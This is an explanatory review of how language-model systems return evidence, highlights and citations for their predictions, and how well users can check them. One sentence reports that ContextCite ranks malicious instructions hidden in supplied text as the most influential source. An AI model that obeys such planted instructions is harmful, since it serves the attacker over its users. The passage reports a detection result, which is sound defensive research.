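# Evidence for the predictions of language models, and whether users can check it

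## What is evidence for a prediction, and how does it differ from an explanation of the model?

Many computer systems make predictions about text, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a sentence in a news article is propaganda, or what illness a patient's record points to. A growing number use language models, which are programs that have learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of writing. These models are often right and sometimes wrong, and users cannot tell which from the prediction alone. Some systems therefore return each prediction with a passage of text, which researchers call evidence, so that a person can read it and judge whether the prediction is correct.

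Suppose a model reads a long clinical note and predicts pneumonia. If the doctor rereads the whole note to check the prediction, the model has saved her no work. If she accepts the prediction without checking, she will miss any mistake the model makes. But if the system also points to one sentence, such as the radiologist's remark about the chest X-ray, she can check the diagnosis in a few seconds. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) defines evidence as "information that gives users the ability to quickly verify the correctness of predictions". The paper's other example is a large photograph labeled "hamster", where the small patch showing the hamster is enough to verify the label. The full clinical note is not evidence in this sense, even though it contains everything the doctor needs, because she can't check it quickly.

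A classifier is a model that assigns each document one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative". It reads the document as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A span is a continuous stretch of words, and an evidence annotation is a human's marking of the spans that justify a label. The annotation is represented as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each token inside a marked span and a 0 for every other token. A system that extracts evidence is meant to produce the same row. Pruthi and colleagues score the system's row by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's tokens that the human also marked) and recall (the share of the human's tokens that the system found).

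### The forms that support can take

Word highlights are the oldest and simplest form. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the most common version, in which a method scores each token by its importance to the prediction and the interface can then colour the high-scoring tokens. The scores can come from attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each token when it processes the others. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to estimate a token's average contribution when it joins different groups of the other tokens. Single words can be hard to interpret. In Sun's example, a fact-check about the Rodney King riots, the top tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A method that pairs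 whole spans can instead show the reader an understandable connection between "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

Free-text explanations are sentences that a model writes to justify its answer. The model may write them before, after or along with the answer, and they can include information that is not in the input. Text in which the model writes out intermediate steps before reaching its answer is called chain of thought.

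Retrieved passages come from documents outside the input, which the system searches for relevant material. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), every participant could open two such documents, but only some saw a free-text explanation of the model's verdict or of its uncertainty. The experiment thus separated the documents from the model's account of its verdict. A citation links a statement generated by a model to a source that is supposed to support it.

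None of these forms guarantees the reader evidence for the prediction. A coloured phrase may be the part of the note that confirms the diagnosis, or only a word that happened to affect the classifier's output.

### Evidence and local explanations

A local explanation is an account of why a model made one particular prediction. It aims to bring out "the reasons behind predictions", a phrase Pruthi and colleagues take from the 2016 paper on LIME, but they find this aim under-specified. Local explanations are specific to a model, since two classifiers might give a review the same label for quite different reasons. Nobody has a list of either classifier's true reasons, so there is no ground truth to compare an explanation with. Evidence, however, is specific to the task. The sentence that confirms pneumonia does so whichever model made the prediction, so people can mark such sentences in advance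 and a researcher can compare the system's choice with theirs.

Pruthi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-line review: "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." Suppose a classifier labels it negative. The word "horror" may well have influenced the label, because horror films tend to get lower ratings than other genres in the IMDb collection of film reviews. If so, an accurate local explanation of the classifier would highlight "horror". But Pruthi and colleagues observe that no expert would mark that word as the justification for a negative label. The review criticizes the film for lacking cohesion, and a reader who sees "lacks cohesion" highlighted can confirm the label at once.

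The observation about horror films goes back to *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), which also explains what is wrong with relying on such words. Kaushik and colleagues call the association between genre and verdict spurious because it arises from confounding (a common cause, for instance) and no causal path runs from one to the other. One can test for this by imagining an intervention. The review would still be negative if the horror film were turned into a comedy, but not if the film were given cohesion. Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers do something close to this with 2,440 reviews, changing each one so that the opposite verdict applied while making no unnecessary edits. The workers swapped modifiers, added sarcasm and altered star ratings. After training on the original reviews, a bidirectional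 LSTM, an older type of classifier, got 79.3% of original reviews right but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, not much better than chance. When the training data included both versions, genre no longer predicted the verdict. BERT, the language model on which Pruthi and colleagues built their own system, did better on the rewritten reviews, so not every classifier relies on genre to the same extent.

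An engineer can learn from the highlighted "horror" that the classifier relies on a shortcut that may fail on other reviews, but the highlight doesn't help a person who wants to know whether this review is negative.

The same distinction appears in work on large language models that write answers instead of choosing labels, where both evidence and explanation had been called "attribution". Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separate corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds training material that influenced the model to produce it. Formally, a function v(z, s) scores a source s against a piece of output z, and any source that reaches a threshold α counts as an attribution. For corroboration, v can measure whether s entails z, without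 involving the model. For contribution, v has to depend on the model, because it concerns a counterfactual about what the model would have produced. *ContextCite* (2024) makes the same distinction for the material in a model's prompt. The same source can both support an output and influence it, as when a model repeats a memorised training document word for word. A user may also want both kinds of attribution. For example, a lawyer with a machine-written document needs sources that show it follows local law, and may also need to know which training documents the model borrowed from.

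### Where annotated evidence came from

People were marking evidence in documents well before Pruthi and colleagues proposed extracting it for users. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to train better classifiers with less data. A label marks a film review as negative but doesn't show which words make it negative, so the researchers asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. They called these highlights rationales.

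One of the three marked 1,800 reviews, with between eight and nine rationales in each on average. From every review they made altered copies with a rationale cut out, and during training they required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. For a positive review x and its altered copy v, the classifier's weights w must satisfy w · x − w · v ≥ μ, where μ is the minimum gap. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. In a side experiment, a classifier that learned only from the highlighted phrases did worse than one that learned from everything except them, so a classifier can use much besides the words that justify a label to a person.

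The marks used as ground truth also varied between annotators. When four annotators worked on shared sets of reviews, their averages ranged from about 5 to about 11 rationales per review. Between 75% and 91% of each annotator's rationales overlapped at least partly with someone else's. But in four instances, one annotator's support for a negative verdict partly overlapped with another's support for a positive one. One of these instances involved a sentence that begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Under the guidelines, annotators also did not have to mark everything, so a system can lose points for picking a good phrase that nobody highlighted.

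In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) later modeled how an annotator chooses what to highlight, again to learn a better classifier. Pruthi and colleagues call this the reverse of their own problem. They used the highlights in the 2007 film reviews to train a system that returns spans along with its label.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and what users do

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drove the model's output, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. If a classifier relies on genre, highlighting "horror" is faithful but not very plausible, while highlighting "lacks cohesion" would be plausible but unfaithful. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood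 the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, and that human judgement of an explanation therefore measures only its plausibility. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it.

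High overlap with human marks is therefore a success for a system that extracts evidence. When a method is meant to explain the model, the same overlap shows only that the explanation resembles what a person would have pointed to.

In verification, a user determines whether a prediction is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes verification from faithfulness and links it to the hope of complementary performance, in which a person and a system together do better than either would alone.

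Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, in which the user accepts or rejects the system's output. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator who trusts a machine may not have time to engage it, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that someone who distrusts a system may still have to rely on it.

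Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis, and say that overreliance is typically unintentional. People also mistakenly reject correct outputs, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. A questionnaire about trust will not show which mistake a person is making. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of reliance, make the same point about trust measurements in general.

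The case for evidence is that it lets users check predictions, that checking builds trust, and that trust leads to adoption, the decision to use a system at all. Pruthi and colleagues assert this in their introduction. For the claims about trust and adoption, they cite older work on automated aids, recommender systems and LIME, and they ran no user study of their own. They evaluated their system on whether its labels were right and how well its spans matched the annotations.

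So even the link from evidence to checking is untested, and one of their sample outputs suggests why it needs a test. The system can extract spans for either label. From a favourable review that opens by disputing the critics, it extracts "an enjoyable movie and a good time" as support for "positive" and "this movie is unfunny and dreadfully boring" as support for "negative". The second span is the critics' opinion, which the reviewer goes on to reject. If the classifier had wrongly labelled this review negative, a user who read only the negative span would have thought the label well supported, and more trust would have made things worse for that user. Few experiments seem to have shown people evidence and observed what they do with it, and in 2026 Warren and colleagues still described the role of evidence as "surprisingly under-researched".

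## How can a classifier learn to return evidence with its label?

Labels are usually easy to collect; film sites, for example, already store a star rating with each review. Evidence annotations take much more work, because someone has to read each document in full. A research group might have labels for all n training documents but annotations for only m of them, with m far smaller than n. A system that picks the label first can learn different things from this data than one that picks the passage first.

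Write x for a document, y for its label and e for the evidence, the row of 1s and 0s described above. The system needs a model of p(y, e | x), the probability of a label and a set of evidence tokens together, given the document. Pruthi and colleagues factorise this in two ways. One puts extraction first:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | e)

An extractor picks the passage, and a classifier then labels the document from the passage alone. Words outside the passage can therefore affect the label only through the choice of passage. Strictly, the last factor should be p(y | x, e). Dropping x assumes that the rest of the document has no bearing on the label once the evidence is known. Training is awkward because both factors involve e, so a method that learns only from annotated passages can use just m of the n documents. To use the remaining labels, the method has to find passages itself, guided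 only by whether they help predict the label, and it may pick a word such as "horror" merely because it does.

The other order puts the label first:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | y, x)

Here a classifier reads the whole document and predicts a label, and an extractor then looks for evidence for that label. This version needs no independence assumption. The classifier can train on all n documents and the extractor on the m annotated ones. However, the classifier may have relied on words outside the extracted passage, so the passage may support the label without explaining why the classifier chose it.

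### Extracting first

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained an extractor with no evidence annotations at all. A network they call the generator gives each word a probability of selection, and another network, the encoder, predicts the label from the selected words. The two train together to minimise the expected value of

‖enc(e, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ eₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |eₜ − eₜ₋₁|

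where eₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t. The opening term is the squared error of the encoder's prediction. The middle term counts the selected words. The last counts how often the selection starts or stops, so it favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter relative to accuracy.

Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews, in which drinkers rate appearance, smell and other aspects separately. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the generator selected were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a baseline that chose words by attention weight. This test is fairly lenient because it counts a word as correct if it is on the right topic, whether or not it justifies the rating.

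The method was hard to train. A text of l words has 2ˡ possible selections, too many to average over, so Lei and colleagues sampled a few at each step and used them to make a noisy estimate of how to adjust the generator. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, rebuilt the method on BERT and trained it from five random starting points. On single sentences from film reviews, its classification score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across the five runs. They also found that the generator tended to end up selecting the whole text or none of it.

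Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, avoided the sampling by paying for annotations. Their system reads a trial report and determines whether a treatment significantly raised, significantly lowered or did not significantly change an outcome, compared with an alternative. Doctors wrote and answered 10,137 such questions about 2,419 articles and marked the supporting text. In the pipeline version of the system, one model learns to flag sentences that contain evidence, and another learns to answer from those sentences.

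The reports average about 4,200 words, so a pipeline's accuracy depends heavily on whether it flags the right passages. A neural classifier that received the doctors' own passages reached an F1 of 0.74, while the neural pipeline, which had to find the passages itself, reached about 0.42. The best model that had to find its own evidence reached 0.52. It read the whole report instead of selected passages, using attention first trained on the doctors' marks. Reading the evidence was evidently much easier than finding it, and if a pipeline misses the right sentence, its classifier never sees it.

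Jain and colleagues developed FRESH, a method that trains the parts separately without annotations. An ordinary classifier is trained on full documents and used only to score the tokens, for instance by attention weight. A simple rule then selects a passage, either the top-scoring tokens or the best-scoring unbroken span of a fixed length. A second classifier is trained on these passages alone and makes its predictions from them. With 30% of each film review, FRESH scored 0.94, against 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. On the single sentences where the older method's scores had varied widely, the best version of FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

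They also asked crowd workers to label 100 film reviews. The workers got 92% right from FRESH's unbroken passages, but they also got 84% right from unbroken passages chosen at random. The reviews averaged 728 words, so a 30% passage has more than 200 words, and that much of a review tends to reveal the verdict wherever it comes from. A passage this long also fits poorly with the definition of evidence as something a user can check quickly.

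Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, tackled length directly. The information bottleneck is a principle for compressing something while keeping what matters for a particular purpose. Let X stand for the document, Y for the label and E for the passage. One then minimises

I(X, E) − β I(E, Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the balance. A good passage thus reveals a lot about the label and little else about the document. Mutual information is hard to compute for text, so Paranjape and colleagues minimise an approximation. They choose a target share of sentences to keep, say 20%, and penalise the extractor when its selection probabilities stray from that share. They had found the sampling method unstable too, and replaced it with a smooth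 approximation to the yes-or-no choice for each sentence.

On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the extractor kept 22% of the sentences on average, close to its target of 20%. With only a penalty on length, it kept 4%. Marking the evidence in a quarter of the training documents raised token-level F1 from 42.7 to 63.9 on a fact-checking task, but only from 27.5 to 28.2 on film reviews.

Paranjape and colleagues selected whole sentences in their main experiments. Pruthi and colleagues point out that an extractor that selects single tokens can satisfy the bottleneck objective by picking a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The classifier can then predict the label from the punctuation alone. The punctuation is faithful evidence, since the classifier used nothing else, but it is useless to a reader.

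### Classifying first

Pruthi and colleagues reversed the order so that their system would predict the label from the whole document and use the annotations only to learn extraction. The system first uses BERT to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. A special token at the start of the input represents the whole document, and the classifier predicts the label from that token's vector.

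The token vectors also go to a tagger, which gives every token a 1 or a 0. The tagger is a linear-chain conditional random field (CRF), a model that scores a whole sequence of tags at once instead of choosing each tag in isolation:

p(e | y, x) = (1/Z) exp( Σₜ Σₖ φₖ fₖ(eₜ, eₜ₋₁, xₜ, y) )

Each fₖ is a feature of the token at position t and its tag, and φₖ is the weight the model learns for that feature. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible tag sequences add up to 1. Emission features connect a token's tag to its BERT vector or, in another version, to the attention the token receives from the special token. Transition features connect a tag to the tag before it. People highlight phrases more often than single words, so the tagger can learn a transition weight that makes a 1 more likely after another 1.

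To take account of the label y, the tagger has two copies of each emission feature with separate weights, one active only when the label is negative and the other only when it is positive. The word "brilliant" can then count towards an evidence tag when the label is positive and against one when it is negative. The tagger normally receives the label that the classifier has just predicted, but it can also receive the opposite label. That is how it found a negative span in the favourable review quoted earlier. Pruthi and colleagues recommend using the opposite label for mixed documents and when the classifier is unsure of its prediction.

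The classifier and the tagger share one BERT and train at the same time, so the tagger can use what BERT learns from the plentiful labels.

Pruthi and colleagues trained on 25,000 labelled film reviews and had 1,200 more in which Zaidan and colleagues' annotator had marked the evidence. They kept 300 of the marked reviews for development and 300 for testing. The reviews averaged more than 600 words. Their other task was to detect propaganda in individual sentences from news articles. It had 10,800 labelled training sentences, 5% of them with marked evidence. A reader can check a single sentence without highlights, so this task tests the tagger more than the usefulness of evidence.

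The table gives the F1 scores that Pruthi and colleagues report for evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged over five runs. Supervised attention, a method they took from Zhong and colleagues, trains the model to spread its attention evenly over the marked tokens and keep it low elsewhere. The bottleneck and pipeline methods select sentences, so they have no score where the input is one sentence.

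| Method | Film reviews | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck, no annotations | 12.3 | – |
| Pipeline | 14.0 | – |
| Information bottleneck, 25% annotated | 18.1 | – |
| Top attention weights, no annotations | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Extraction alone (BERT and CRF) | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Supervised attention | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| Label and evidence together | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| The same, tagger receives predicted label | 46.3 | 41.2 |
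| The same, tagger receives true label | 46.8 | 45.0 |

The sentence-level methods score worse here than a reader might judge them, because annotators marked phrases. A system that returns the whole sentence around the right phrase loses precision for every extra word.

Most of the improvement on reviews comes from having annotations. Without them, using the top attention weights as evidence scores 27.7, while a tagger that learns only from the 1,200 marked reviews scores 42.6. Training the tagger together with the classifier adds 2.8 points, and giving it the predicted label adds another 0.9. Label accuracy hardly changed, at 93.2% compared with 93.1% for a classifier that returned no evidence. The pipeline labelled only 76.9% of reviews correctly.

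For propaganda, giving the tagger the predicted label didn't help, and the score slipped from 41.5 to 41.2. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which mislabelled many sentences. When they supplied the true label instead, the score rose to 45.0. This may be partly because sentences without propaganda have no marks, so the true label shows which sentences to leave unmarked. A wrong label can lead the tagger to mark the wrong evidence. This is a problem for a system meant to help people catch wrong labels, although a careful reader could notice that the marked passage supports the label only weakly.

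Pruthi and colleagues then reduced the number of annotations. On film reviews with fewer than about 100 annotated examples, the ranking reversed and supervised attention did best because, unlike the CRF, it adds no parameters to BERT. Above that number, their own method was ahead. On propaganda, their method did best at every number of annotations. Training the two tasks together helped less as annotations increased, as one would expect if the labels were compensating for missing annotations.

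### What a score of 46 means for a reader

Suppose a negative review contains the invented sentence "The acting is superb but the plot drags badly in places". An annotator marks "the plot drags badly", and a system returns "drags badly in places". If each word counts as one token, each has marked four tokens and they share two. Precision and recall are both 2/4, so F1 is 0.5. Intersection over union divides the shared tokens by all the tokens that either marked, which gives 2/6, or about 0.33.

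Researchers also use intersection over union to decide whether two spans match. They set a threshold, count a system's span as correct if its overlap with an annotated span reaches the threshold, and compute F1 over whole spans. The choice of threshold can change the score greatly. The system above gets a perfect score for this sentence at 0.1, the threshold Paranjape and colleagues used, but would get zero at 0.5. The number of tokens a system selects also affects such scores, so *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) averages its span score over 19 different selections.

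Another system might return "superb but the plot". This span also shares two of its four tokens with the annotator's span, so it gets the same scores of 0.5 and 0.33. But a reader who saw only those words would find no criticism of the film in them, and might even take them for praise.

Pruthi and colleagues pool the token counts over all the test reviews. On pooled counts, intersection over union equals F1/(2 − F1), so an F1 of 46.3 means that about 30% of the tokens marked by either the system or the annotator were marked by both. It does not mean that 46% of reviews come with usable evidence. Very different systems could get that score. One with 80% precision and 32% recall would show mostly good phrases but leave out many others like them. One with 30% precision and full recall would make the reader read more than two irrelevant words for every relevant one. The first system is much better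 for checking a label, since one clear phrase can be enough. A perfect score is also unattainable in practice, because the annotators differed so much over what to highlight.

### Large language models

Tagging suits BERT because it produces a vector for every token of its input. The large language models that now do much of this work generate new text, and they have no built-in way to point to a span of their input. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) describes the usual workarounds. A prompt can ask the model to copy out the document with tags around the relevant spans, give the positions where each span begins and ends, or quote each span so that a program can search for it in the document.

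Each of these can fail. Models tend to tidy text as they copy it. One input contained the place name "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and a model quoted it without the spaces, so the search found nothing. Models also count characters poorly, and the positions they give often fall in the middle of words. A short quotation may occur several times in a document, which makes it unclear which occurrence the model quoted.

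Semin and colleagues solve the copying problem by restricting what the model can write inside a quotation. The model can start at any token in the document, but must then either copy the next token or close the quotation. Every quotation therefore appears in the document, though it may be the wrong one. They compared the strategies on four tasks, including finding names and translation errors, using open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Tagging gave the most consistent results, but the model has to write out the whole document each time, which is wasteful when the evidence is one phrase in a 600-word review. Quoting was competitive and usually much shorter. Positions worked badly unless the researchers inserted numbers into the text for the model to refer to. None of the four tasks is evidence extraction, so the ranking might differ there.

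The wording of the request also matters. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that large models often choose peripheral words from the prompt, such as those that describe the possible labels, when asked for the words most important to their predictions. That request is for a local explanation, so a developer who wants evidence should probably instead ask for the words that justify the label to a reader.

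In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave six models written guidelines and had them mark propaganda in articles from the collection that Pruthi and colleagues used. The models' F1 against expert marks, ignoring the type of propaganda, ranged from 17 to 34. The 2020 tagger scored 41.2, but this doesn't show that prompting is worse. Kasner and colleagues used whole articles of about 900 words instead of single sentences, had the models distinguish 18 types of propaganda, and measured overlap in characters. Their models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger.

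They also judged 216 of the models' annotations by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one. These came from the propaganda task and from a task of finding errors in machine-written reports. About half were fully correct, but the correct ones overlapped with the human annotations by only 51% of characters, and by 24% when the category also had to match. On the error-finding task, they also judged 108 annotations by crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test, and found about 45% correct. Low overlap with human annotations can therefore mean that the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or both made reasonable choices.

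Developers can still fine-tune a generative model to label each input token, as BERT does, though this takes more computing than prompting. Smaller classifiers also still learn from words that people have marked as evidence. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a recent form of supervised attention, in which the model learns to attend to the words that at least half of the annotators marked, then returns the words it attends to most as its rationale. However, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found no apparent relation between a model's skill at finding such words and sufficiency, a measure of how well the marked words alone support the model's label.

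The larger change may be in the supply of annotations, whose scarcity shaped all the methods of 2020. For the error-finding task, Kasner and colleagues put the cost of marking 1,000 texts at about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with one of the better models. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses a large model to highlight the important words in short film-review sentences that no person has marked, and then trains a smaller system on the highlights. With a prompt that the researchers developed using 30 hand-marked sentences, the large model reached an F1 of 0.66 (precision 0.58, recall 0.77). At that precision, a person would not have marked about four in ten of the highlighted words, and the smaller system learns from those words too.

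## How do large language models supply evidence for what they write?

A classifier returns one label, and the evidence for it is somewhere in the document the user supplied. When a chatbot answers a question in a paragraph, some of its statements may be right and others wrong, so each one needs its own support, which may be on a web page the user has never seen. The chatbot can also cite a page that does not exist. This cannot happen when the evidence is a phrase highlighted in the user's document, although the phrase may be the wrong one.

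### Ways to attach a source

Most current systems search before they write. WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022) were early models that answered questions with citations, but their developers relied on commercial search engines and human judges, which made the work hard to repeat. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced ALCE, a benchmark with fixed document collections and automatic scoring. ALCE divides the documents into 100-word passages because people can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page. A retriever, a program that ranks passages by their relevance to the question, selects the top 100. The basic version puts the top five in the model's prompt, along with the question, two worked examples and an instruction to cite. The model then writes its answer, citing the supporting passages by number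 after each statement.

Gao and colleagues also tried more elaborate versions with ChatGPT. Letting it search again while it wrote made its citations worse. Giving it summaries of passages let it use ten instead of five and made its answers more accurate, but summaries lose detail, and its citations got worse on two of the three sets of questions.

A system can also write first and search afterwards. In one version, ChatGPT answered from memory and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, these answers covered 18.6% of the points in a reference answer, compared with 12.0% when ChatGPT was given five passages to read first. But the attached passages fully supported only 15.5% of the statements, compared with 51.1% when ChatGPT was given the passages first. Gao and colleagues found that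 ChatGPT often wrote correct statements from memory that resembled none of the candidate passages, whereas irrelevant passages in the prompt easily distracted it. Citations added afterwards also don't show how the model reached its answer, because it wrote the answer before the search. A system called RARR also revises the answer to agree with the documents it finds.

A user given a link to a long page still has to find the relevant sentence, so some systems return the source's own words, either copied or located by position, as in the strategies that Semin and colleagues compared. Anthropic's citation feature for developers, which Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Cited but Not Verified*, gives the character positions of the supporting text. When a program takes the words directly from the source, the model cannot invent them, but it can still leave out context the reader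 needs. For example, it could quote "The drug halved mortality" without the previous sentence, which explains that the subjects were mice.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues measured how often this happens in open-source research agents (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026). In these systems, one model condenses search results, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles a long report with citations. Of the verbatim snippets, 3.8% in Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent had lost necessary context. When AI-Q instead summarised all the documents from a search in its own words, 62.0% of the sentences contained a mistake. The comparison somewhat favours the snippets, because a paraphrase can also fail by dropping a citation. But MS-Agent's summaries of single documents contained mistakes only 0.9% of the time, so combining documents seems to be more of a problem than paraphrasing them.

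### Removing sources to measure their influence

All these methods aim to give the reader text that supports a statement. *ContextCite* measures which parts of the prompt led the model to produce it. The method divides the supplied text C into d sentences and makes altered versions of it, each with a random selection of sentences removed. A row v of 1s and 0s records which sentences remain. For every version, the model computes

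f(v) = p(R | C with the sentences marked 0 removed, Q)

which is the probability of giving the same response R to the question Q. The model does not write a new answer. It only calculates how likely the old one would have been. ContextCite then fits a simple formula to the results:

log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

The left side is the log-odds of the response, which can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢ is the influence score of sentence i. If a response has a probability of 0.9, removing a sentence with a weight of 3 lowers it to about 0.31. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method fits the weights with LASSO, which pushes most of them to zero. This also keeps the number of altered versions small. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, and two of those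 sentences accounted for most of the effect.

Influence scores can help users check a statement even when no text supports it. If the model has misread a sentence, a search for supporting text finds nothing, but ContextCite can point to the misread sentence so the reader can see what went wrong. If no sentence has much influence, the statement probably came from the model's training. In one experiment, using 1,000 questions from each of two collections, Llama-3-8B was considerably better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the most influential sentences than when it saw the whole text. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in the text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

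The method requires a lot of extra computation. It also assumes that the effects of different sentences can be added together. When two sentences state the same fact, removing only one changes little, so the formula can understate the importance of both.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Earlier sections used recall and precision to compare a system's tokens with a person's marks. For citations, the two terms have different meanings and don't require a person's marks. Gao and colleagues start with a function φ(p, s), which equals 1 if passage p entails statement s (s must be true if p is) and 0 otherwise.

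Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, taken together, entail it.

Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation scores 0 if its statement has a recall of 0 or if the citation is irrelevant, meaning that its passage does not entail the statement alone but the other cited passages together do. Every other citation scores 1.

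Suppose a chatbot writes four statements about an invented bridge and cites five passages, A to E.

| Statement | What the cited passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A gives the year. B is about another bridge. | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| It carries 9,000 vehicles a day and closed for repairs in 2019. | C gives the traffic. D reports the closure. | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
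| The repairs cost $4 million and led to a higher toll. | E gives the cost but does not mention the toll. | 0 | E: 0 |
| It is the oldest bridge in the county. | No citation. | 0 | – |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. C and D both count because neither passage is enough without the other.

The result depends on what counts as a statement. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SourceCheckup, a system that breaks an answer into single claims and accepts a claim if any source in the answer supports it. The bridge answer contains six claims and its sources support four, so it would score 67% instead of 50%. Wu and colleagues also count the answers in which every claim is supported, a test the bridge answer would fail. Percentages from audits that use different units are therefore hard to compare.

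People can decide whether a passage entails a statement, but this is slow, so most researchers use a model. Gao and colleagues used an existing model with 11 billion parameters, trained on pairs of texts labeled for whether the first implies the second. It matched human decisions 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. More recent audits usually give a large language model, known as an LLM judge, the source and the statement and ask whether the source supports the statement. In a test on 284 medical statements and sources, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88.0% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

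Errors at this rate can still distort an audit. Suppose that 10% of statements lack support and that the judge gets one in ten wrong, whether or not they have support. It will correctly flag 9% of all statements and wrongly flag another 9%, so the audit will report that 18% of statements lack support. Developers who use the judge to improve a system may also overestimate the improvement. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic recall score, that score rose from 75.3% to 83.9% on one set of questions. Human judges found about half as large a rise, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

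### Sources that do not exist

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,200 questions based on medical pages from the Mayo Clinic's site, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum, then put them to five leading models of early 2024. For the models without web access, only 40% to 70% of the cited web addresses worked.

Web search has made invented sources much rarer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counts an address as invented if it doesn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy of it. A real page that doesn't load and was never archived would also count as invented. By this test, ten search products and research agents from 2024 and 2025 invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses they cited. Google's research agent had the highest rate. OpenAI's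 had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its broken links led to real pages that had since gone offline. In a larger test with questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of the addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited on health and medicine failed to load, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

Programs can catch broken links fairly easily. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks web addresses and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell below 1% for all three; for GPT-5.1, it had been 16.0%. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

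Audits can also wrongly report real sources as invented. The original version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked about the figures, a re-examination found that errors in the checking software had produced the result, and the revised paper withdrew it.

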